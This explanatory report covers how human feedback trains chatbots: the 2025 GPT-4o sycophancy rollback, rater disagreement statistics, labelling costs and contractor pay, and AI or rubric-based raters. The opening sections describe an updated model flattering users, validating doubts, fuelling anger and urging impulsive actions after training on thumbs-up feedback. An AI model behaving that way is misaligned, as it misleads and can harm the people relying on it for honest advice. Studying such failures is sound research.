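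OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

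For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-based reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs-based reward 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.4 higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, so changing the weights alone makes training push the model toward flattery.

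Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could put people's mental health at risk, and that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and users who tried the new model in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Expert testers who talked to the model didn't identify sycophancy, but some worried about changes in tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

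OpenAI released the update despite a few testers' unease because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which partly repeated the signal that the company had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the test and the training signal.

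The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from sycophancy and let users choose among several personalities. In its second account, published on 2 May, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, add a trial phase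 for volunteers and announce even small updates more clearly.

The thumbs-based reward probably contributed, but OpenAI did not report its weight or the result of training without it. The company also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Meta's experiment is better evidence that a reward based on users' reactions can change a chatbot's personality, because Meta changed only the weight on that reward.

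### Finding the careful users

Some of the noise in user feedback comes from people who click without reading. Companies can check paid raters with hidden test questions, as Scale AI did, but can't insert them into a user's conversation. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a check that works when a chatbot occasionally shows two answers and asks which is better.

Their idea is to take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Suppose careful users prefer the stronger model's answer 74% of the time. Someone who clicks at random will pick it 50% of the time. For users in between, Cai and Li use the formula

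chance of picking the stronger model = ½ + a × (μ − ½).

Here μ, the rate for careful users, is 0.74, and a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full care). A user with attentiveness 0.5 would pick the stronger model 62% of the time.

The company sees only the choices, so it has to infer from them how careful each user is. Suppose half of all users are fully careful and half click at random. If someone picks the stronger model's answer in 35 of 50 comparisons, the probability that they are careful is about 98%. If they pick it in 30 of 50, the probability is about 21%. In practice the company also doesn't know how many users are careful, so the program starts with a guess, calculates how attentive each user probably is, revises the guess to fit those results, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation. The company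 can estimate μ by asking engineers or language experts to judge a few dozen pairs.

Cai and Li tested the method with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They removed the least attentive fifth and trained a model on the remaining choices with DPO. In four settings, this raised the model's win rate over its untuned version by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because careful and careless users then look alike.

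The simulation made the problem easier than it would be in a real product. A reward model made the careful choices and a coin toss made the careless ones, as the formula assumes. Real users may read short answers closely and skim long ones. The method also assumes that everyone prefers the stronger model equally often, so a careful person who likes the weaker model's brief answers could look careless. And it can't remove a bias that careful users share. People who read a flattering reply carefully may still like it, so this filter would probably not have prevented the GPT-4o problem.

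### Praise and complaints in conversation

Users also give feedback in what they write. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations and labelled 109 conversations by hand. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error, explained how to correct it or asked for something missing.

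Finding these messages automatically was harder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. In one of the collections, many of the users who praised an answer were trying to get the model to do something harmful and were encouraging it to continue, so rewarding every praised answer would reinforce some harmful ones.

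Liu, Zhang and Choi then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned two smaller models on the new answers. With conversations from WildChat, the collection closer to everyday use, using the complaints raised one model's score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on a test of longer and more complex questions from 27.97 to 23.38. The model scored highest on the test of longer questions, at 28.74, when it was trained on new answers to randomly chosen prompts.

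This may be because the longer questions already gave clear instructions. Training on complaints encourages a model to guess what the user wants but hasn't said, which helps with a vague request but can make the model depart from a precise one. Complaints may be more useful for showing developers where a product fails than for training a model to answer better.

### Keeping the code and liking the reply

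Whether a programmer keeps a piece of code is a safer training signal than whether a chatbot user clicks a heart on a reply. Programmers have to work with the code they keep, so if it doesn't run, they will usually find out soon and remove it, however friendly the model's tone. Clicking a heart has no such consequence for the user, who may never learn that the advice was bad. Keeping code is also a narrower signal, because it reflects one decision that programmers make anyway, for a purpose the model's developers understand. A heart may reflect accuracy, warmth or relief at being finished. Problems are also easier to find in kept code, because the developers can run it.

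Whether users keep code can still be a misleading sign of its quality. The code may run but contain a security hole that nobody notices for a year. It may also stay in a project because nobody has read it, which is more likely when an agent writes a lot at once. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since the user will judge a finished result. That depends on users checking the result properly. If they only glance at it and read the agent's confident summary, keeping the code becomes much more like liking a reply.

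The share of code that users keep can rise without the model improving at any task. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people change their requests in response to a model. If the model suggests easy follow-up tasks, or fails at hard ones until users stop asking for them, more of its work will succeed. Developers running A/B tests will count this as progress unless they also check whether the two groups still ask for the same things.

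The online shop could also record narrow signals, such as whether its service agents send the model's draft unchanged and whether the customer has to write again about the same parcel. These signals can mislead, because an agent in a hurry may send a poor draft and some customers give up without complaining. But an agent who knows the shop's rules would probably delete the promise of a refund from reply A, while the customer would have given that reply a thumbs up.

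## How far human comparisons can be trusted

A customer may like a reply's promise of a refund while an agent deletes it, because they want different things from the reply. But two agents with the same job and instructions can also choose differently, and what the shop should do depends on why they disagree.

When two of a shop's support agents disagree about which of a model's two replies is better, one of them may have misread a reply or clicked the wrong button. Asking more people usually corrects for this. The agents may also have read the instructions differently. If the shop asked for the more "helpful" reply, one agent might take that to mean informative and the other comforting. The shop then needs to reword the question, since extra votes would only show which reading is more common. If both understand the question but one likes brief replies and the other likes warm ones, neither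 is mistaken, and the shop has to decide whose taste the model should follow. The replies may also be so alike that neither agent has a preference, and each picks one because the form requires an answer. A "no preference" button would help with that.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Diverging Preferences*) looked for causes of disagreement in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer in 14% and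 24%.

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. That may well be right, but they inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters. Two raters can disagree about a long answer because one likes detail, or because the other stopped reading halfway.

### What an agreement rate measures

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. For two raters, the usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa, which works like the rough scale for comparing the two summarisation projects:

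κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for larger groups of raters.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, each judged by three experts. Two experts preferred the same report 71.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.43 after correcting for the 50% agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.50 for questions about law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts, where fewer claims can be checked and taste matters more.

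Chance agreement is much higher when raters nearly always give the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked the materials for a new benchmark. On one question, one of them accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Their actual agreement and chance agreement were both 99.5%, so kappa was 0. This doesn't mean they were careless, because they rejected only one item between them, which is too few to tell whether they would have spotted the same bad items.

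Many datasets also record how much better one answer is. Researchers then often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. If two raters each call a different answer "slightly better", this measure treats that as a small disagreement, although their labels are opposites for DPO.

The table includes three more sources. *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests chatbots' emotional intelligence, measured agreement among three raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describe two datasets for which the chip company NVIDIA collected comparisons from three to five people per pair. The last two rows come from Zhang and colleagues.

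| Judgments | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| AttuneBench, 2026 | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| Research reports, 2026 | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered, 2025 | – | 0.89 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered, 2024 | – | 0.88 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, unfiltered, 2024 | – | 0.49 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from ratings, unfiltered, 2024 | – | 0.39 (weighted) |
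| MultiPref, unfiltered, 2024 | – | 0.27 (weighted) |

Filtering accounts for much of the two highest figures. HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.84. Dropping pairs whose average was a tie raised it to 0.88, although no rater had changed a judgment. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would match, so keeping the three most similar votes would give perfect agreement. Filtering may still produce better training data, but the kappa after filtering is a poor measure of how well the raters agreed.

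The research-report project treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper limit on how well any model could predict their choices, and says its own model, at 65.7%, comes close. The real limit is probably higher, which would leave the model further from it. Suppose every expert picks the more popular answer in each pair 83% of the time. Two experts would then agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of pairs, but a model that always picked the popular answer would match an expert 83% of the time. The limit would be 71.4% only if experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others.

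### What errors do to the learned score

Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer reply B to reply A, but 20% of labels flip at random. B then wins

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

of the comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons that the better answer wins. The flips reduce the gap from 2.20 to 1.05.

Collecting more judgments soon shows which reply is better. A single label favours B 74% of the time, the majority of three labels does so 83% of the time, and the majority of nine does so 94% of the time. But more judgments don't reveal B's true share, because its share of the labels settles at 74% however many people vote. A developer who knew that 20% of labels were flipped could calculate the true share as (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9, but usually nobody knows the flip rate.

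Random flips also shrink clear preferences more than weak ones. When 20% of labels are flipped, a true 60% preference appears as 56% and keeps about three-fifths of its reward gap, while a true 99% preference appears as 79% and keeps less than a third. The reward model can therefore give only a moderate penalty to a fault that almost every careful rater would reject.

A bias that raters share can reverse a ranking. Suppose B's score is 1 point higher than A's, so careful raters choose B 73% of the time. If A is longer and raters' preference for length adds 1.5 points to its score, A leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of comparisons. Collecting another million comparisons would measure that 62% more precisely but wouldn't correct the bias.

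Developers can turn some biases into random noise. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later answer may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Showing answers in random order stops a preference for the second answer from favouring any one kind of answer. Developers can't randomise away a preference for longer answers in the same way, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

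### Raters who contradict themselves

Counting raters' votes assumes that each rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have none. They cite a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording may change it. A measurement artefact comes from the task going wrong, for example when the rater misunderstands it or doesn't read the answer. They would discard non-attitudes, ask more carefully where preferences are constructed, and repair the task or screen the raters to deal with artefacts.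 They would do all this before combining people's different preferences.

Researchers tested consistency in two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person had scored identical answers at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. An answer that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real preference that had not yet settled.

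In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, and the same rater's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but raters scored it more than 15 points lower than the other in 7.9% of cases.

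Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers judged consistency by comparing how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random prompts. They then took majority votes from groups of five raters, drawn either from everyone or from the more consistent half.

That measure of inconsistency is questionable. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a stalker's request has noticed a real difference, but will tend to score as less consistent than someone who gives both 90. The counts in the appendix on this test also make the result less striking. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Dropping any half would probably change the outcome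 of some close votes, so the useful comparison is with a random half.

The more consistent half of the raters applied a stricter standard, scoring prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The abstract presents this gap between the halves as the shift from removing inconsistent raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

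### Whether inconsistency means having no preference

Both tests used scores, so some of the instability may come from the scale. The person who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no idea what number it deserved, but might still have chosen it over an insult every time. Comparisons avoid that problem, though they can also be unstable when the answers are close.

The researchers also had to judge what a rater could plausibly care about, and they called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a preference that anyone might have about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed this way, which follows almost directly from the definition. The reactor example can also be explained by a lack of knowledge, since someone who knows nothing about reactors may not realise that two technical requests amount to the same thing, and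 would need to have them explained more than to form an opinion.

The rate of inconsistency is also unclear. In the main text, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 involved the same answer, and different answers may deserve different scores. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, based on a far larger set of pairs.

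Ghafouri and colleagues concede several of these points themselves. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference that is worth training on. They note that they cannot observe what raters were thinking, that PluriHarms offered only seven suitable pairs of prompts, and that one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. They also don't know whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. In their follow-up survey, the roughly 13% of participants who were inconsistent were two people out of 15. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that its raters were all in the United States and judged prompts in English, without seeing a model's answers.

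Consistency doesn't prove that a preference is sound, either. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, or who always picks the longer answer, will pass every repeat test. The paper makes a good case for testing raters against themselves, but its figures can't show what share of judgments reflects no preference.

### Confidence, length and format

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers put instructions before each prompt to make models answer more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowdworkers reported with those that experts found. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in hesitant ones. Telling models to be less assertive also raised wrongful refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the instructions changed more than tone. The result is still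 fairly convincing, because crowdworkers and experts judged the same answers.

The evidence on length and format is less direct. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that raters tend to favour long answers, but in their own samples, individuals disagreed about how much detail they wanted. In the second summarisation project, extra length explained only part of the largest model's lead over human summaries. Format appeared as a cause in a fifth to a third of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined. In all these cases, the answers also differed in other ways. A cleaner experiment would show raters the same content as paragraphs and as a bulleted list, or with and without padding. Lambert considers length and format easier to correct for than flattery, presumably because a program can count words and bullet points.

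Experts are most useful when an answer contains something to check. In the experiment on tone, they found fewer factual errors in more complex answers, while crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed with complexity. But experts still differ in taste, as those who compared research reports did. MultiPref could help separate the two effects. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers judged each of its pairs. The kappa of 0.27 covers all four, so it doesn't show whether the experts or the crowdworkers agreed more among themselves.

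### Raters who ask a chatbot

Wang and colleagues encouraged the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference to check facts on the web but prohibited them from using language models. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and reports its choice records the chatbot's preference as a human one. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. The developer may also unknowingly break the chatbot company's terms of use.

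The usual checks would probably miss raters who consulted the same chatbot. Such raters would agree with each other unusually well, raising kappa, and might also give consistent answers to repeated questions and pass many hidden tests. HelpSteer3-Preference asked raters for a sentence or two explaining each choice, but a chatbot can write that too.

Swapping the order of the answers might catch some raters who use a language model to compare them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that put position bias in AI judges at between 25% and 75%, whereas the gap among their own raters was about 5 percentage points. The figures for AI judges come from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, so a developer would have to check whether current models still show this bias. Banning raters from using AI makes the rule clear, but it doesn't show how many obey it.

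### What repairs achieve

Some evidence supports asking raters clearer questions and supervising them more closely. OpenAI's raters agreed with its researchers far more often after closer training in 2020, though the task had also changed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing "helpful" with narrower criteria such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written". This should reduce differences in interpretation, but someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts.

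Calibration gives a team a chance to find such differences before most of the work is done. In the typical six-week contract with a data company that Lambert describes, the first weeks are partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches. Repeated questions can then check whether each rater answers consistently. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery Through Human Alignment* (2026) used only five, so a single slip changes a rater's score by 20 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per rater, with at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

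Repeated labels from different people reduce random error, as the majority votes of three and nine people showed. They are also the only way to see which pairs divide raters. A team that mainly wants to reduce random error might do as well by spending the money on new pairs, since a reward model learns from many similar comparisons at once.

Better data seems to improve reward models. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset with strict quality control, scored above 80% on a hard test of chat answers, while similar models trained on three older datasets scored no higher than 60%. The older datasets also contained answers from weaker models, so cleaner labels explain only part of the difference.

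In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) keep the disagreements and estimate how reliable each rater is. Their method, RGPO, repeatedly updates its estimates, as Cai and Li's filter for careless users does, but it also infers the most likely true label for each pair. It drops pairs whose final label is a tie and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable raters agree.

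The weighting discounts contested pairs only mildly. With five equally reliable raters, a pair split three to two gets a weight of 0.51, more than half the 0.88 given to a unanimous pair. Most of the benefit seems to come from the revised labels, which treat 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. When Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with DPO, RGPO raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 35.6% to 38.3%. The rate was 37.5% with the revised labels but no weighting, and 35.8% with weighting but no reliability estimates.

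The researchers tested RGPO with two models, two datasets and three training methods, with three scores for each combination. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores and lowered four. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO, which had done very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. Training on that dataset wasn't always worthwhile, even with RGPO. The other model, Qwen2.5, did worse after training than before it on AlpacaEval 2, the test behind the win rates above, under all three methods, with or without RGPO. On Arena-Hard, which has harder requests, it improved slightly with DPO and IPO, and RGPO added about two percentage points to each result.

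The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and AI judges scored the results. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgments as if it were one rater. The reliability estimated for the third position, for example, may therefore combine many people's work. Even in MultiPref, reliability estimates were unstable for raters who had judged only a few pairs.

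RGPO also assumes that each pair has one true preference, which it infers from what raters tend to choose. Huang and colleagues describe this inferred preference as a statistical summary and do not claim it is the only correct answer. But RGPO, like Cai and Li's filter, can treat an unusual judgment as a careless one. If most of the shop's raters like generous replies, the agent who checks the refund rules will look unreliable, and RGPO will give her choices less weight.

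## What human judgments cost, and what can replace them

Most ways of making comparisons more reliable raise costs, because they involve hiring better-qualified people, giving them more time, or asking several of them about the same pair. Suppose a project needs 5,000 comparisons. If ordinary raters spend three minutes on each and earn $20 an hour, the work takes 250 hours and costs $5,000. If three specialists judge every pair, each spending ten minutes on it and earning $150 an hour, the work takes 2,500 hours and costs $375,000, or 75 times as much.

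### Checking the budget

For a single task, 5,000 pairs is realistic. Ziegler and colleagues needed about that many choices for each of their style tasks. The research-report project had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs, which is close to the design of the expensive version. Summarisation took far more judgments. At three minutes each and $20 an hour, the roughly 65,000 judgments in the second summarisation project would cost $65,000 and take 3,250 hours, in line with the thousands of hours that Stiennon and colleagues reported.

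Ten minutes may be too short for a specialist who has to read a patient's history or a long report. If specialists needed twenty minutes, the cost would double to $750,000.

Reported pay varies widely. The table draws on three articles about Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Katherine Bindley's article appeared in The Wall Street Journal in January 2026 and also ran in Mint. The others are The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job boom* (2025) and Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine.

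| Worker or work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | up to $250 | Bindley |
| Contractors with PhDs, law degrees or Wall Street experience | up to $200 | The San Francisco Standard |
| Poet | up to $150 | Bindley |
| Copywriter | from $45 | Dzieza |
| Video editor | up to $45 | Bindley |
| Labelling what appears in Instagram videos | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |

So $150 is plausible for a specialist and $20 for routine work. But several of these figures are the most a worker could earn, and the average may be much lower. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each per day, but the hourly rate depends on how many hours they work.

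A developer who hires through such a company also pays for its services. Mercor's payments to contractors, at $4 million a day, come to about $120 million a month. In November 2026 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put its latest monthly sales at $250 million, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). The contractor payments were reported three months earlier and have probably grown since, but unless they doubled, customers pay noticeably more than the workers receive. The $375,000 in the example covers only the workers.

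### From crowd workers to professionals

According to Dzieza, ChatGPT learned from thousands of people whom companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired to write and grade answers. Around the start of 2025, people in the industry began to worry that this grading produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code works. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in fields that have no such check, from finance to advertising.

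Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology companies, and it moved into training data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that it raised $750 million in November 2026 at a $20 billion valuation, double that of a year earlier. NDTV reports that Scale was valued at around $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and cites a Forbes estimate of about $24 billion for Surge. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available.

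Comparisons are only part of what these companies sell. Their workers also write ideal answers, explain how they reached them, and create emails and spreadsheets from invented companies for a model to work with. One common job is to find a request that the model can't handle and write the criteria for a good answer. Workers also check one another's criteria. So we can't infer from the companies' revenues how much developers spend on comparisons. Foody says that Mercor has grown faster in the past six months because businesses have started to evaluate and train their own models. That would mean more demand for the narrow adaptation discussed here, but he has an interest in persuading businesses to do so.

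The workers include professionals between jobs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Some do well, such as a playwright Dzieza met who made $10,000 a month. But most of the more than 30 workers he interviewed described projects that stopped without warning and then required more work in less time. In one case, Mercor closed a project for Meta with about 5,000 workers and invited them to a new one, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. The new rate is below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Mercor told Dzieza that such work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

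The work stops and starts partly because of how developers use the data. A developer orders a batch of chemistry tasks, trains on it, looks at the result and orders something slightly different. The new instructions may take longer to follow than the data company allowed for in its price, so the company cuts workers' pay or shortens their deadlines.

### What deadlines may do to the data

One retail expert was writing requests for Mercor that were meant to make a model fail. The company cut the target time for each task from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the program that tracked her working time, asked two chatbots how to write a request that they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound less like AI. Mercor forbids this, and a spokeswoman told Bindley that the company has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI.

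Other workers followed the rules about chatbots but recorded fewer hours than they worked. Chris, a television producer, read the instructions with the tracker off and worked unpaid when he went over the target, because he had seen colleagues disappear after admitting that they were slow. This may help the quality of the data, since he still worked carefully, but it gives the developer a false record of how long careful work takes. If a task needs five hours and the worker records three and a half, his real hourly pay falls by 30%, and the next project will probably get a target of three and a half hours too.

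Paying by the task creates a similar pressure. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who labelled data for Invisible Technologies said she earned more by completing more tasks. A rater paid this way loses money by spending an extra five minutes checking a source.

Comparisons may be especially vulnerable to rushed work, because a hurried choice looks the same in the data as a careful one. Haste may have led OpenAI's 2019 raters to favour copied summaries. The more reliable raters of 2020 could ask the researchers questions. By contrast, when Mercor reopened the Meta project at lower pay, it had deleted the help and support channels, and workers could no longer message one another. High turnover also means that more judgments come from people still learning the instructions.

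None of this evidence shows how much time limits and contracts harm raters' judgments. Dzieza's interviewees are not a random sample, and some had good reason to be angry with the company. Measuring the harm would take an experiment in which raters judged the same pairs under different time limits and contracts. Until somebody runs one, a developer can at least ask a supplier how it sets its target times, whether it pays raters for reading the instructions, and how many of the original raters are still on the project.

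### Asking people only about the difficult pairs

One way to spend less is to have an AI model label all the pairs and have people check only those on which it seems least certain. A reward model will learn more from a human judgment on two replies it scores almost equally than from one on a pair where it already gives the right reply a 99% chance.

Suppose an AI labels 5,000 pairs and gets 1,000 wrong, and there is enough money for specialists to check 1,000 pairs. If they choose pairs at random, they will correct about 200 errors, leaving about 16% of the labels wrong. If they instead check the 1,000 pairs whose two responses have the closest scores, and 400 of those are mislabeled, only 12% of the labels will remain wrong.

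In 2025, Microsoft researchers led by Yifei Xu tested a method of this kind called RLTHF. They trained a reward model on AI labels and used the pattern of its scores to find pairs that the AI had probably labelled wrongly. People corrected some of those pairs, and the researchers retrained the reward model and repeated the cycle. On two public datasets, including the Reddit summaries, they reported matching the results of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work. In the illustrative budget, 7% of the specialists' bill would be about $26,000.

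MultiPref, the dataset in which experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs, was collected in 2024 to study a related idea. A model was trained to predict which pairs would benefit most from a human label. People labeled only those pairs, and an AI labeled the rest. The mixture produced better reward models than either human or AI labels alone.

These savings depend on the AI being uncertain where it is wrong. In the example, 600 wrong labels remain among the pairs on which it seemed confident. If the AI reliably prefers the longer reply, the pairs it mislabels for that reason will have large gaps in score, and nobody will check them. The two public datasets cover fairly ordinary judgments, and an AI that makes occasional mistakes about Reddit posts may make systematic ones about infertility treatment. A developer can check for this by also sending people a random sample of the confident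 pairs. In a sample of 200, the specialists in the example would find about 30 errors.

### AI raters

A developer can go further and leave out the human labels altogether. The developer gives a language model the instructions, the request and both answers, and asks which answer is better. The model's probabilities for replying "1" or "2" show how strongly it prefers one of them. Because the order of the answers can affect the result, the developer asks again with the order reversed and averages the two results. If the model gives answer B a probability of 80% when it comes second and 60% when it comes first, the label is 70% for B.

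Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared this with human feedback in 2023, under the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They used the Reddit posts and comparisons from the second summarisation project. Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 71% of the time. For the model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. When the judges compared the AI-label and human-label models directly, they preferred each half the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

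Summarising suits an AI rater because everything it needs is in the post. Judging answers in specialised fields often requires knowledge that is in neither answer. A 2024 study led by Annalisa Szymanski had dietitians and mental-health specialists compare answers in their own fields, and had an AI judge compare the same answers. The experts agreed with the AI 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where chance would give 50%. Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary variation between people, since the experts who compared research reports agreed with one another only 71.4% of the time. The AI judges were also older models than those available now.

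More recent models come close to experts on a narrower question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 whether answers in medicine and science met written criteria. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with human graders, the three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about as high as human graders score against one another in published work. But people had already decided what to look for, and it is easier to agree on whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects than on which of two treatment plans is better.

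An AI rater also falls back on its own preferences wherever its instructions don't cover something. The shop would have to tell it that staff can't promise refunds and which kinds of apology sound insincere. If the shop leaves out the guidance on apologies, the rater will still choose between two apologies, and the policy will learn the rater's preferences.

### How a professional's criteria become a score

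A rubric puts more of those instructions in writing. For each request, an expert lists what a good answer should contain or avoid and weights each item, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one. In the version Mahmoud and colleagues describe, an answer earns the weight of each desirable item it contains and each undesirable item it avoids. Its score is that total divided by the sum of all the weights.

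For the late parcel, the shop's rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says where the parcel is | 3 | no | yes |
| Says when it should arrive | 3 | no | yes |
| Explains how to reclaim the delivery fee | 2 | no | yes |
| Promises a refund that the rules do not allow | −4 | yes | no |

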